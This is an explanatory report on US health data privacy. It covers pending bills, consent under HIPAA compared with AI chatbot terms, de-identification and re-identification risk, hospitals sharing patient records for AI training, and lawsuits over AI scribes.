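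It is unclear whether HIPRA would end opt-out training. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard limits how much information an organisation uses, not the purposes it uses it for. HHS could follow that pattern, allowing training on health chats but restricting which details are included. The bill also directs HHS to permit uses that match people's "reasonable expectations", and companies and privacy groups would surely disagree about what that means. According to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Introduces Bill to Protect Americans’ Private Health Data*, Cassidy said when he introduced the bill that people's health data should be "only collected and used with their consent", but the committee's version requires less than that.

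The committee also removed a duty that would have directly affected products like ChatGPT's Health feature. The original bill would have required an app that received records through a patient's right of access to warn the patient that HIPAA no longer protected the records. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy lists this among the original provisions, along with a requirement to get consent before selling the records.

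Gary Hsuanyu Liu, a legal scholar, writes for the Petrie-Flom Center that the HIPRA bill leaves most of the substance to regulators, who would have 18 months to write the main rules. He expects them to be cautious because they will anticipate lawsuits. He adds that the bill would give HHS explicit authority, which the department lacked when a court struck down its 2024 rule on reproductive records. People would gain rights to see, correct and delete their data, but not to sue. Stronger state laws, including Washington's, would remain in force.

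### The Health and Location Data Protection Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit data brokers from selling or sharing health and location data, and anyone else from supplying it to them. Its definition of health data includes "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system", so a message to a chatbot about a sore back would qualify.

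The bill has exceptions for HIPAA-compliant activity, for newsworthy information and for people who sign a HIPAA-style authorization. Individuals, the FTC and state attorneys general could sue. Civil penalties could reach 15% of the annual revenue of the violator's parent company, far more than a large business would pay under HIPAA's yearly caps.

The bill would not stop an AI company from training on its own users' chats or selling them directly to an insurer that kept them for its own use. The company would not count as a data broker because it collected the chats from the users themselves, and the insurer would not count as one unless it passed the data on.

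### Will either bill pass?

HIPRA has been on the Senate's calendar since 4 August 2026, the last action recorded in the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. It still needs votes in the full Senate and the House. The data-broker bill is further behind. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced it in the House as H.R. 9482 on 25 June, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate bill of the same name, S. 4946, on 13 July 2026. Both went to committee, and neither appears to have moved since. None of the original sponsors is a Republican.

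HIPRA will lapse if it has not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The unanimous committee vote suggests that it could attract support again, but Cassidy's term also ends that month, so someone else would have to reintroduce it. His Democratic co-sponsor, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, will still be in the Senate. If the next Congress passed the same text in mid-2027, the main privacy rules would not be due until about the end of 2028.

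## What do people consent to when the terms allow whatever the law permits?

Organisations often use phrases such as "as permitted by law" to describe what they do with personal data. A person who accepts those terms agrees to uses that the document doesn't list. Those uses are set by statutes and regulations, which differ from place to place and which lawmakers can change after the person has agreed.

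The model notice that HHS publishes for clinics tells patients that the clinic is "allowed or required to share your information in other ways". It lists those ways under headings such as research and lawsuits, but the detailed conditions are in the HIPAA regulations. In its May 2026 privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to share data with "government authorities, industry peers, or other third parties in compliance with the law" and gives six grounds for doing so, including protecting its property and preventing fraud.

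An organisation must do what the law requires, but it can choose not to do what the law permits. HHS lets clinics promise stricter limits on using and sharing information than the law sets, and its model notice suggests adding a line such as "we never market or sell personal information". A clinic that writes only "as permitted by law" can still use or share information in any way the law allows.

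### One sentence under three sets of rules

Suppose a notice contains the sentence "We may use and share your information as permitted by law", and the information is "My back has hurt since the car accident."

HIPAA prohibits hospitals from using patient records in any way it does not permit or require, so in a hospital "whatever the law permits" refers to a list that the patient could look up. The phrase gives the hospital no new powers, because the regulations grant the same permissions whether or not the patient has read it. The hospital also could not use the phrase alone. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a hospital's notice must describe each purpose for which it may use records without authorization, give at least one example each for treatment, payment and operations, and reflect any stricter state law.

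An AI service might use the same sentence in a state where no privacy law covers health chats. No general prohibition applies there, so "permitted" means anything that no law forbids, and no list of those uses exists. The company has also promised very little that the FTC could enforce.

In Washington, the sentence gives the same company almost no permission, because accepting general terms does not count as consent under the My Health My Data Act. Companies also cannot infer consent or bundle it with other consents, according to the commentary published by Privacy + Security Academy. A company that wants to do "whatever the law permits" with information about a Washington user's back pain therefore has to ask for consent separately.

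| | Hospital under HIPAA | AI service in a state without such a law | Same AI service in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does "permitted by law" refer to? | A list of uses in federal regulations | Everything that no law forbids | What is necessary for the service, plus what the user specifically agrees to |
| Is the sentence enough on its own? | No. The notice must describe the purposes. | Usually | No. The company must publish a health data policy and get consent for other uses. |
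| Can the organisation put old data to a new use? | Yes, if HIPAA permits the use and the earlier notice reserved the right to change | Often, by rewriting its terms, though the FTC may treat this as unfair | Only after disclosing the purpose and getting the user's consent |

The permissions can change while the wording stays the same. HHS's 2024 rule restricted what hospitals could disclose about reproductive care until a judge struck it down in June 2025. The November 2026 rule added community organisations to those who may receive records. A patient who signed a form in 2023 did not have to sign anything new either time.

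Organisations can also change their notices, as OpenAI did with its health privacy notice in November 2026. Under HHS's model notice, changes "will apply to all information we have about you". A clinic must wait until the date on the revised notice to make a material change, but it does not need the patient's agreement.

### Four things called consent

People use the word "consent" for at least four different acts, which involve different amounts of information and different costs of refusing.

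| | What the person learns | Can they refuse? | What does refusing cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent to treatment | The purpose of the treatment, its main risks and the alternatives | Yes, with exceptions such as emergencies | The treatment |
| Acknowledging a privacy notice | How the organisation may use records in general | Yes | Nothing, but the clinic may still use the record as HIPAA permits |
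| Signing an authorization | Which information goes to whom, why and until when | Yes | Usually only what the disclosure was for, such as a life insurance policy |
| Accepting an AI service's terms | Whatever is in the terms and the policies they link to | Only by not using the service | The service |

Informed consent to treatment concerns what a doctor does to the patient's body. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a leading American case, a surgeon performed spinal surgery on a 19-year-old with back pain without mentioning a risk of paralysis that he put at about 1%. The next day, the patient was paralysed after a fall in hospital. The court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Many states instead ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Under either test, the doctor must explain the particular treatment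 to the particular patient, but consent to that treatment does not determine who may read the patient's records.

Patients often sign the privacy acknowledgment at the same desk where they consent to treatment, and sometimes on the same form, so they may think they are agreeing to the uses in the notice. The signature shows only that the clinic handed over the notice. HHS's *Notice of Privacy Practices* says that the law does not require patients to sign, and that signing does not mean they have agreed to any special uses of their records.

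An authorization is the only one of the four that HIPAA treats as permission to use data. A clinic generally may not combine it with another document, for example by putting a release to a drug company inside a treatment form. If the clinic asked for the authorization, it must give the patient a copy. An authorization is invalid if it has expired, if a required part is blank, or if the clinic knows that an important statement in it is false.

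Accepting an AI service's terms is closer to signing the acknowledgment in how much people learn, but it has much more legal effect. American courts usually enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, even if the user never read them. One click can cover many documents. King and colleagues found that OpenAI relied on at least six policies to govern its use of chats. Users must accept all the terms or go without the service, but they can often refuse model training afterwards and keep the service, if they know that the setting exists.

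### Who reads the notices?

Few people read commercial privacy policies. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, measured the policies of popular websites and estimated that an American would need hundreds of hours to read the policy of every site they visit in a year once.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 university students to join a social network that, unknown to the students, did not exist. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service allowed the network to share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses. Students may be more careless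 than other adults, and joining a social network is less serious than discussing an illness, but 98% is too high for these differences to explain fully.

People also misunderstand what it means for a site to have a privacy policy. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) analysed national surveys from 2003 to 2015. Most Americans repeatedly gave the wrong answer when asked whether a privacy policy means that a site will not share their information without permission.

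Medical privacy notices are probably not much easier to read. In a 2005 *JAMA* study, Breese and Burman examined notices from major US health care institutions and found most too difficult for many adults. HHS has since published a plain-language model notice, but clinics do not have to use it.

Patients often don't understand what they are agreeing to, even when they give informed consent after talking with a doctor. *Informed Consent: How Much and What Do Patients Understand?* (Falagas et al., 2009) reviewed research on surgical patients and found adequate overall understanding in only 6 of 21 studies. A conversation still has an advantage over a privacy policy, because the patient can ask questions and the doctor can notice confusion.

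Better writing would make the terms shorter and plainer, but it would not do much to clarify "as permitted by law", because a careful reader who understood every word would still not know what the law permits.

### How much defaults decide

If people do not read the terms, the default setting largely determines what happens to their data. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to be notified about other surveys. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48% agreed, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to avoid being contacted.

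In the best-known study, *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who would donate was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no preset answer. These answers were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence about real donation than about how people respond to a question.

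*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 experiments with more than 73,000 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its use by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for such a small change. The effect varied widely between studies. It tends to be stronger when people take the default as a recommendation or have no firm preference.

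Minnesota began requiring patients' authorization for research on their medical records in 1997. *Potential Effect of Authorization Bias on Medical Record Research* (Jacobsen and colleagues, 1999) examined the effect among Mayo Clinic patients. About 3% refused, and the figure rose to about 21% when the researchers counted people who never answered as refusing. Most of that 21% had not answered, so whether researchers could use their records depended on how the rule treated a missing answer.

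Anthropic's preset training switch works the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish how many users turn training off. Even if they did, a low number would not show that the remaining users approve, because some would not care and others would not know about the setting.

### What chatbot users believe

About three-quarters of US adults are very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, PBS reported from a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation. *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Ipsos, which found that patients are less willing to use AI for health care when it needs their personal data. Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical information software, commissioned the survey.

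There is less evidence about what people think the rules are than about how concerned they are. Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Some mistakenly believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected those conversations as they would protect a session with a therapist. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is. In a 2023 Harris Poll for ClearDATA, a company that sells data security to health care organisations, 81% of Americans assumed that HIPAA covers the data in health apps. This suggests that the mistake is common, although the poll did not cover chatbots specifically.

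John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Healthcare Brew that many users may not know that HIPAA does not cover chatbots outside the health care system. The Washington State Legislature similarly found in the My Health My Data Act that residents expect laws like HIPAA to protect their health data.

People who hold this belief could find "as permitted by law" reassuring. They would be thinking of what the law lets a hospital do with their data while agreeing to the much looser rules for an AI company.

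Some users understand the risk and accept it because the tool is useful. Kikuchi and colleagues report that in Pew's June 2026 survey, 95% of people who use chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, while about a quarter were uncomfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. When people in the uncomfortable group use a service, that is poor evidence that they agree to everything in its terms.

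### What patients believe about AI in their own care

Patients also know little about the AI their doctors use. HIPAA does not require doctors to ask patients before using an AI tool to write up their visits.

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports what the same 3,488 adults said about AI in their care. Of these, 16% said a doctor or other provider had used it, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Most (72%) said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI. The share who wanted to know was 81% for a diagnosis, 72% for taking notes and 56% for scheduling an appointment. Over half (53%) felt they had little or no say over the use of AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

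Doctors report much more use. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and February. Of the 1,342 who answered this question, 72% used at least one of 17 kinds of AI tool. The survey's headline figure is 81%, up from 38% in 2023, but it includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

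The gap between 16% and 72% could exist even if most patients are right, because a doctor who uses AI may use it for only a few patients. The most common use, reported by 39% of doctors, was summarising medical research, which need not involve any patient's data. Another 30% used AI to write documents such as discharge instructions or progress notes, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Ashoo (2026), a physician who compared the two surveys in *Disclosure Without Control*, acknowledges that they measured different things but still considers the gap "a signal". The 46% who do not know whether AI was involved are the clearest sign of a problem, because they could not have agreed to it or objected.

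Ashoo writes that no national rule requires doctors to disclose every use of AI. Texas broadly requires disclosure of AI in health care, while California requires it only for certain AI-written messages to patients and exempts those that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. Ashoo adds that doctors have long used software without telling patients, such as programs that interpret heart tracings or warn of drug interactions. Telling patients about every program would make the important cases easy to miss. In a *JAMA* article that Ashoo quotes, Mello and colleagues propose that the duty to tell patients should depend on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients could do anything meaningful with the information.

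Doctors seem to care less about disclosure to patients than patients do. When the AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear rules on liability came first, and rules on patient consent and on disclosure came last. The question was about what would encourage doctors to adopt AI, so the ranking does not show that they oppose telling patients.

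### Does the case for defaults carry over to model training?

The strongest argument for using medical records by default is that care would suffer if every use needed a signature. Pharmacists and ambulance crews made this case before HHS dropped its consent requirement in 2002.

Requiring every patient's consent would also harm research. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu et al., 2004) reports that nurses tried to get consent from every eligible patient but obtained it from only 39% in the first phase and 51% in the second. About 7% of the patients who enrolled died in hospital, compared with 22% of those who did not, partly because the sickest patients were the hardest to ask. A study of the enrolled patients alone would have made strokes look much less deadly than they are. *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational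 Studies Using Medical Records* (Kho et al., 2009) reviews 17 studies covering more than 161,000 patients. Patients who consented differed from those who did not, but in no consistent direction, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction. England's NHS lets patients opt out of research uses instead of asking each of them to opt in.

The argument about care does not apply to model training, because a chatbot can answer a question without training on it. The argument about research partly applies, because people who volunteer their chats probably differ from those who do not, and a model trained only on volunteers' health questions might serve everyone else less well. People with stigmatised conditions might be the least likely to volunteer. An AI company could therefore argue, as the stroke researchers did, that asking for consent would distort the data.

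Researchers who want to use identifiable records without authorization usually have to convince an ethics or privacy board that asking patients for permission is impracticable. Washington's health data act has a similar exception for research in the public interest that an independent ethics board approves and monitors. AI companies do not submit ordinary training on chats to any such board. They would also struggle to show that asking is impracticable, because they can ask users on screen, as Anthropic did with its existing users in 2025.

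Smaller companies also ask for consent. Since November 2025, Apple has required app developers to get users' "explicit permission" before sharing their data with another company's AI. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, responded by adding a notice at sign-up, Healthcare Brew reported. The notice names OpenAI, Anthropic and other partners that may receive users' messages, and asks users to tick a box if they consent. It covers sharing messages to generate replies, not to train models, and users may still tick the box without reading it. But unlike the phrase "as permitted by law", the notice specifies the recipients and the purpose.

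AI companies can best defend their use of personal data by comparing it to how hospitals use charts to improve their services, which requires no ethics board approval and which patients cannot opt out of. The comparison is fair, but it is as much a criticism of HIPAA as a defense of the companies, and federal law still limits what a hospital may do with the charts afterwards.

A company could avoid a preset answer by requiring users to choose yes or no. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, a required choice produced almost as many organ donors as an opt-out default did. Users might agree less often to share health chats, because people may feel more generous towards a patient who needs a kidney than towards a software company. If most users said no, the company would lose data that it now receives only because people don't change a setting.

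## Are medical records also used to build AI without asking the patient?

Yes, and patients usually have less say in it than chatbot users do. A US hospital may remove identifying details from its charts and let a technology company train AI on what remains, without getting patients' signatures or offering an opt-out. The hospital may also train some models on charts that still include patients' names. These practices are the best evidence for the view that hospitals treat personal data much as OpenAI does.

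### Two ways to remove a patient's identity

HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification. Safe Harbor works from a list in HHS's regulations. The organisation must delete 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employer or household:

- **Names and contact details:** names, telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses.
- **Places and dates:** any place smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year.
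- **Numbers:** Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers.
- **Online traces:** web addresses and IP addresses.
- **The body:** fingerprints, voice prints and similar data, and full-face photographs.
- **Anything else:** any other unique number, characteristic or code.

There are small exceptions. The first three digits of a postal code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Ages up to 89 may stay too.

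Suppose a chart says that a 47-year-old from Toledo came in on 12 October 2026 with back pain after a car accident. Their creatinine was 1.4, up from 1.1 in March. Under Safe Harbor, the clinic would delete the name, "Toledo", "12 October" and "March". It could keep the age, the state, the year, the complaint and both results. But a reader could no longer tell whether the creatinine rose over a week or over seven months, which matters to a doctor and to anyone training a model to predict kidney disease.

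The other method, expert determination, can preserve that information. Someone with suitable statistical training must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. An expert might, for example, approve moving all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which hides the real dates but keeps the seven-month gap. HHS has never set a number for "very small", and HIPAA does not require anyone to publish the analysis. The organisation that wants to share the data normally hires the expert.

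### Why nobody needs permission to sell the result

Once a record meets either standard, the Privacy Rule stops applying to it. The reasoning is that a record nobody can connect to a person cannot expose anyone. So a clinic needs the back-pain patient's signed authorization to sell the chart with the name on it, but it may sell the de-identified version to anyone, at any price.

The clinic also does not need the patient's permission to de-identify records, because HIPAA counts de-identification as a health care operation. A hospital can give identifiable charts to a contractor to de-identify, even if the hospital has no use for the result. The contractor may also de-identify records for its own purposes if its contract with the hospital, which the patient never sees, allows this.

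HIPAA does not prohibit buyers it doesn't cover from working out who the patients are. Hospitals usually prohibit this by contract, and California has required such a clause in most sales of de-identified patient data since 2021. The health privacy bill before the Senate would prohibit re-identification nationally.

### How often can someone identify a patient anyway?

HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) acknowledges that some risk of identifying patients remains even when an organisation applies either method properly. The size of that risk depends on what an attacker already knows.

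Safe Harbor works well if the attacker knows only basic facts such as age, sex and rough location. Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating Re-identification Risks with Respect to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, estimated that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population would have a unique combination of the details that Safe Harbor leaves in. In a test for the federal government, researchers tried to match about 15,000 de-identified hospital records with a commercial marketing database and correctly identified two patients (0.013%).

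The risk is higher when the attacker knows something about the illness. Yoo and colleagues (2018), in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, searched statewide hospital data from Maine and Vermont for people whose hospital visits had been reported in local newspapers. They matched 28.3% of the people in the Maine stories and 34% of those in the Vermont stories. When they reduced the data to the Safe Harbor standard, they still matched 3.2% and 10.6%. These percentages cover only people who had already been in the news, and the Vermont sample was small. But local newspapers do report events such as car accidents that put people in hospital.

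Medical details can also identify a patient. In a 2010 study at Vanderbilt University, Loukides, Denny and Malin found that more than 96% of some 2,700 research patients had a combination of diagnosis codes that no one else in a population of 1.2 million shared. Safe Harbor does not remove diagnosis codes. Most strangers could not use them to identify a patient, because they would need the patient's codes from another source. An insurer, an employee of another hospital or a company holding a second set of health data might have them.

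These studies support HHS's view that the risk is low for an average patient whose record has only a few entries. They are less reassuring about long records, rare conditions and recipients that hold a lot of other data. AI developers want long records and often hold other data.

### Why doctors' notes resist the method

Identifying details are harder to remove from doctors' notes than from a database column of birth dates, which can simply be deleted. A note might say "works nights at the bakery on Main Street, sister of the patient in bed 4", and software has to recognise each identifying phrase because nobody can read millions of notes by hand.

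Software for finding names in medical notes varies widely in accuracy. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one AI model trained on a standard research collection of notes found only 39% of the names in a different hospital's nursing notes, while simpler tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%. Even a 97% success rate would leave 30,000 names in a collection that contained a million. Safe Harbor, read literally, allows no misses, so an organisation that wants to share notes in bulk will often need an expert to certify that the remaining risk is very small.

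Removing every listed item from a record may still not hide the patient's identity. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives the example of a child with cancer whose note mentions a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of service, which together can identify the child even after the obvious identifiers are removed. The study also found that both the software and the human-checked answers used to grade it had missed identifying details, which suggests that some published accuracy figures are too high. Language models make the problem worse because they can search notes for clues to a patient's identity, but they also help to find and remove those clues.

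Images cause similar problems. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) describes a Google project in which the team overlooked X-rays that showed patients' jewellery.

### When may a hospital train on identifiable records?

If training a model counts as health care operations, a hospital may use the full chart without de-identifying it or asking the patient. If the main aim is to produce general knowledge, the training counts as research instead.

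| What the hospital does with its charts | Likely category | Patient's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model to predict which of its own back-pain patients will miss appointments | Health care operations | Not needed |
| Trains a model on its X-rays to learn, for publication, whether software can spot spinal fractures | Research | An authorization, unless an ethics or privacy board waives it |
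| Sends a university charts with names and street addresses removed, but with dates and towns left in | Research on a "limited data set" | Not needed, but the university must sign a data use agreement |
| Gives a company charts with names on them, to build a product for other hospitals | Usually not the hospital's own operations | An authorization, unless the project qualifies as research and a board waives it |

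Whether a project counts as quality improvement or research depends on its purpose, which the hospital is the first to judge. A model that predicts missed appointments could start as quality improvement and become research when someone decides to test it at ten other hospitals. HIPAA's definition of research does not exclude commercial studies, so a company can benefit from a waiver of patient authorization.

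Before granting a waiver, a board must be satisfied that the researchers have a plan to protect the identifiers, will destroy them as early as they can, and will not reuse the records for unrelated purposes. These conditions suit AI less well than a study that ends with a published table, because a company keeps the model after destroying the records and can go on selling it or use it as the starting point for another.

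Patients are easier to identify in a limited data set than in data de-identified under Safe Harbor. Benitez and Malin estimated that 10% to 60% of a state's population would be unique in such a data set, compared with at most 0.25% under Safe Harbor. The protection comes from the data use agreement, in which the recipient promises not to identify or contact anyone.

Federal research ethics rules generally apply only to information about identifiable people, so a company that trains AI on de-identified charts usually does not need an ethics board's approval.

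### Three cases: Royal Free, Ascension and the University of Chicago

From November 2015, the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave the Google-owned AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warned doctors when a blood test, such as the creatinine test in the earlier example, suggested acute kidney injury. The hospitals argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app was part of their care. Most of the 1.6 million had no kidney injury, and the records also covered matters such as HIV and abortions.

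In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the hospitals had broken the law, partly because they had not told patients that their records would be used to test the Streams app. It did not fine them, but it required them to establish a proper legal basis for the arrangement and commission an audit. A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023 because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. Streams did not use AI, although people often cite it as a case of AI training. It applied a fixed formula from the National Health Service.

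Ascension, a Catholic health system with about 2,600 hospitals, clinics and other sites in 21 US states, made a larger arrangement with Google, known internally as Project Nightingale. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed it in November 2019. Google was moving Ascension's records to its own cloud and designing software, including AI, that would suggest changes to patients' care. The records included names and birth dates, and at least 150 Google employees had access to much of the data. Ascension had not told patients or doctors about the project.

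Google was Ascension's business associate, so HIPAA allowed the transfer as long as Google used the records only for Ascension's purposes. Google said it did so and did not combine the records with its consumer data. HHS opened an inquiry but does not appear to have announced any penalty. Ascension shared more patients' records than the Royal Free did and seems to have faced fewer consequences, mainly because US law lets a hospital bring in a contractor without telling patients.

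The University of Chicago's hospital shared patient records from 2009 to 2016 with Google for research on predicting deaths, readmissions and long stays. The researchers had removed names but kept the dates of service, and they included doctors' notes from which software had removed identifying details. Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in 2015, sued both organisations in 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients by comparing the dates with location data from their phones. He also argued that the hospital had in effect sold the records, because it received a permanent licence to use the resulting models.

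The trial judge found it plausible that the licence counted as payment under HIPAA's ban on selling records. She still dismissed *Dinerstein v. Google* in 2020 because Dinerstein had not shown a loss that the law would compensate. In July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground. It held that Dinerstein had suffered no injury that gave him the right to sue in federal court, because he did not claim that Google had tried to identify him and the data use agreement prohibited it from doing so. The courts therefore never decided whether a hospital may trade records for AI software. A patient in Dinerstein's position could usually sue only after the company had identified someone, and the patient would probably never find out that it had happened.

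### Large datasets and licensing deals

Hospitals now pool records in databases much larger than the Chicago dataset. Epic, the supplier of hospital record systems (not the privacy group EPIC), runs one called Cosmos, to which its customers contribute records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), by researchers from Epic, Microsoft and Yale, describes Cosmos as holding de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. The researchers used the records of 118 million of those patients to train models that predict a patient's next diagnoses, test results and hospital visits. The training data consisted of 115 billion coded events and left out doctors' notes, which are the hardest part of a record to de-identify.

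Other companies sell access to patient data. A group of US health systems set up Truveta to license their pooled, de-identified records to drug companies and researchers. Tempus, a company that tests tumours for cancer clinics, announced in April 2025 that the drug maker AstraZeneca and the AI company Pathos would pay it $200 million in data licensing and development fees for a cancer model trained on Tempus's de-identified data. Tempus has this data because doctors order its tests when treating their patients.

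Hospital insiders can profit too. In 2018 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, gave the start-up Paige.AI exclusive rights to use its archive of 25 million tissue slides. *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that the hospital and some of its doctors and board members held stakes in the company. The hospital had not asked patients, and its pathologists objected.

Patients can't easily find out whether their records were used this way, because the list of disclosures they can request under HIPAA does not cover de-identified records or limited data sets.

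### AI scribes: how a visit becomes data

An AI scribe records a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. One study found that scribes cut documentation time by a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment and after-hours work on records by 29.3%, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. That saving matters in an appointment of about 15 minutes, and the doctor can look at the patient instead of a screen.

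When the patient describes the back pain, a phone or tablet in the room records the whole conversation. The app sends the audio to the vendor's servers, where software turns it into text and a language model drafts a note. The doctor is supposed to check the draft before it enters the chart. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the law firm Potter Handy filed against two Californian hospital groups, describes this process for Abridge, one of the leading products.

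A scribe therefore gives the clinic a complete transcript, much like a chat log, including remarks about a marriage or a job that the doctor would have left out. But the patient has weaker rights to it than a ChatGPT user has to a chat log, which the user can export in full. A Washington judge ruled that patients have no right to the recordings and compared them to handwritten notes, according to AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

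The vendor is normally a business associate under HIPAA. Its contract with the hospital must require it to return or destroy patient data when the contract ends, if feasible. The contract may let the vendor use patient data for its own "proper management and administration". It is debatable whether this covers improving a product, so a careful vendor would not rely on it. A clause that lets the vendor de-identify transcripts and train on them is safer. Audio is harder to de-identify because voice prints are among HIPAA's 18 identifiers.

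HIPAA does not require clinicians to ask patients before recording a visit with an AI tool, but recording laws may. Federal law and most states allow a recording if one participant agrees, so the doctor's agreement is enough. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's. Kaiser Permanente requires its mental health clinicians to get consent before they use Abridge. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), several of them said that the consent process does not explain where the recordings go, how long they are kept or who can hear them. The clinicians could not tell patients because Kaiser had not told them either. One clinician, who is also a union representative, said that managers recommend the tool to colleagues who fall behind on their notes.

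If an AI scribe puts a detailed account of a therapy session into the chart, the account loses HIPAA's extra protection for psychotherapy notes, which covers only notes kept separately.

Patients have filed several lawsuits since 2025:

- **Sharp HealthCare, San Diego (November 2025).** A patient, Jose Saucedo, says he learned of the recording only when he read his notes, which stated that he had consented. His suit claims that the software inserted that sentence automatically. It estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, as de Marco (2025) reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. The clinic allegedly told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.
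- **Sutter Health and MemorialCare, California (April 2026).** Three patients say they had no clear notice that an AI tool would record them. Their complaint says that the vendor "may" use recordings for "model improvement", but it offers no evidence that Abridge did.
- **Dayton Children's Hospital, Ohio (November 2026).** A parent alleges that the hospital let Abridge use children's conversations to improve its products, without telling families. Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, quotes the hospital as saying that it strongly disputes the claims.
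- **Pennsylvania (reported in November 2026).** O’Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*, describes a suit under the state's wiretapping law.

None of these cases appears to have reached a ruling on whether the hospital broke the law. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so the cases rely mainly on other laws. California's recording law allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of harm, so recording 100,000 patients could in theory lead to $500 million in damages. Sums like that may change hospitals' behaviour more than HIPAA's penalties do.

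The Dayton case is the most relevant to AI training because it concerns what happened to the recordings afterwards. Ohio requires only one participant's consent to a recording, so the family probably cannot win just by showing that the hospital recorded them. Much may depend on whether Abridge de-identified the conversations before using them. If it did, and its contract allowed that, HIPAA would probably permit the training the parent objects to.

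### How this compares with training on chats

| | Hospital shares de-identified charts | AI company trains on consumer chats by default |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone identify the person? | Seldom, if the organisation meets HIPAA's standard. The risk is higher for notes and rare conditions. | More easily. Companies say they reduce or filter personal details, but no fixed standard applies in most states. |
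| Can the person refuse? | Usually not | Usually yes, if they find the setting |
| What is the purpose? | Almost any, including a commercial product | Improving the company's own models |
| Who checks? | An expert or a checklist. An ethics board only if the data stay identifiable and the project is research. | Usually no one outside the company |
| Who gains? | The hospital and the buyer, and perhaps later patients | The company, and perhaps later users |

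Medical records and chatbot conversations are most alike in why people provide the information and who profits from it. In both cases, people give information to get help with their own problem, and a company uses it to build something it can sell. Neither the patient nor the chatbot user gets a share of the money, although both may benefit from better software.

Hospitals have a stronger case than chatbot companies that the data they share is hard to trace to a person. "My back has hurt since the car accident" is harmless in a table of millions of coded visits, but in a chat it may appear alongside a street name, a boss's name and an account of a drinking problem. Hospitals also share data under contracts that prohibit re-identification, and if HIPAA's standard is breached, the full Privacy Rule applies again.

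AI companies give people more choice than hospitals do, since their users can usually turn training off. Hospitals can reply that removing a patient's identity is a substitute for asking, which is reasonable if the worry is exposure. But it does not help a patient who objects to the use itself, for example because they do not want their records to help a drug company set its prices. A hospital could let such patients opt out, but it would have to record their choice before de-identifying the records, since afterwards it should not be able to tell which ones are theirs.

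## Can the data be sold to insurers, advertisers or data brokers?

HIPAA bars US clinics and health insurers from selling identifiable medical records without the patient's signed authorization. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to sell conversations, but most states have no similar ban that would stop them if they changed that policy. Insurers have less need to buy health data because claims and signed releases already give them medical records.

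### What HIPAA counts as a sale

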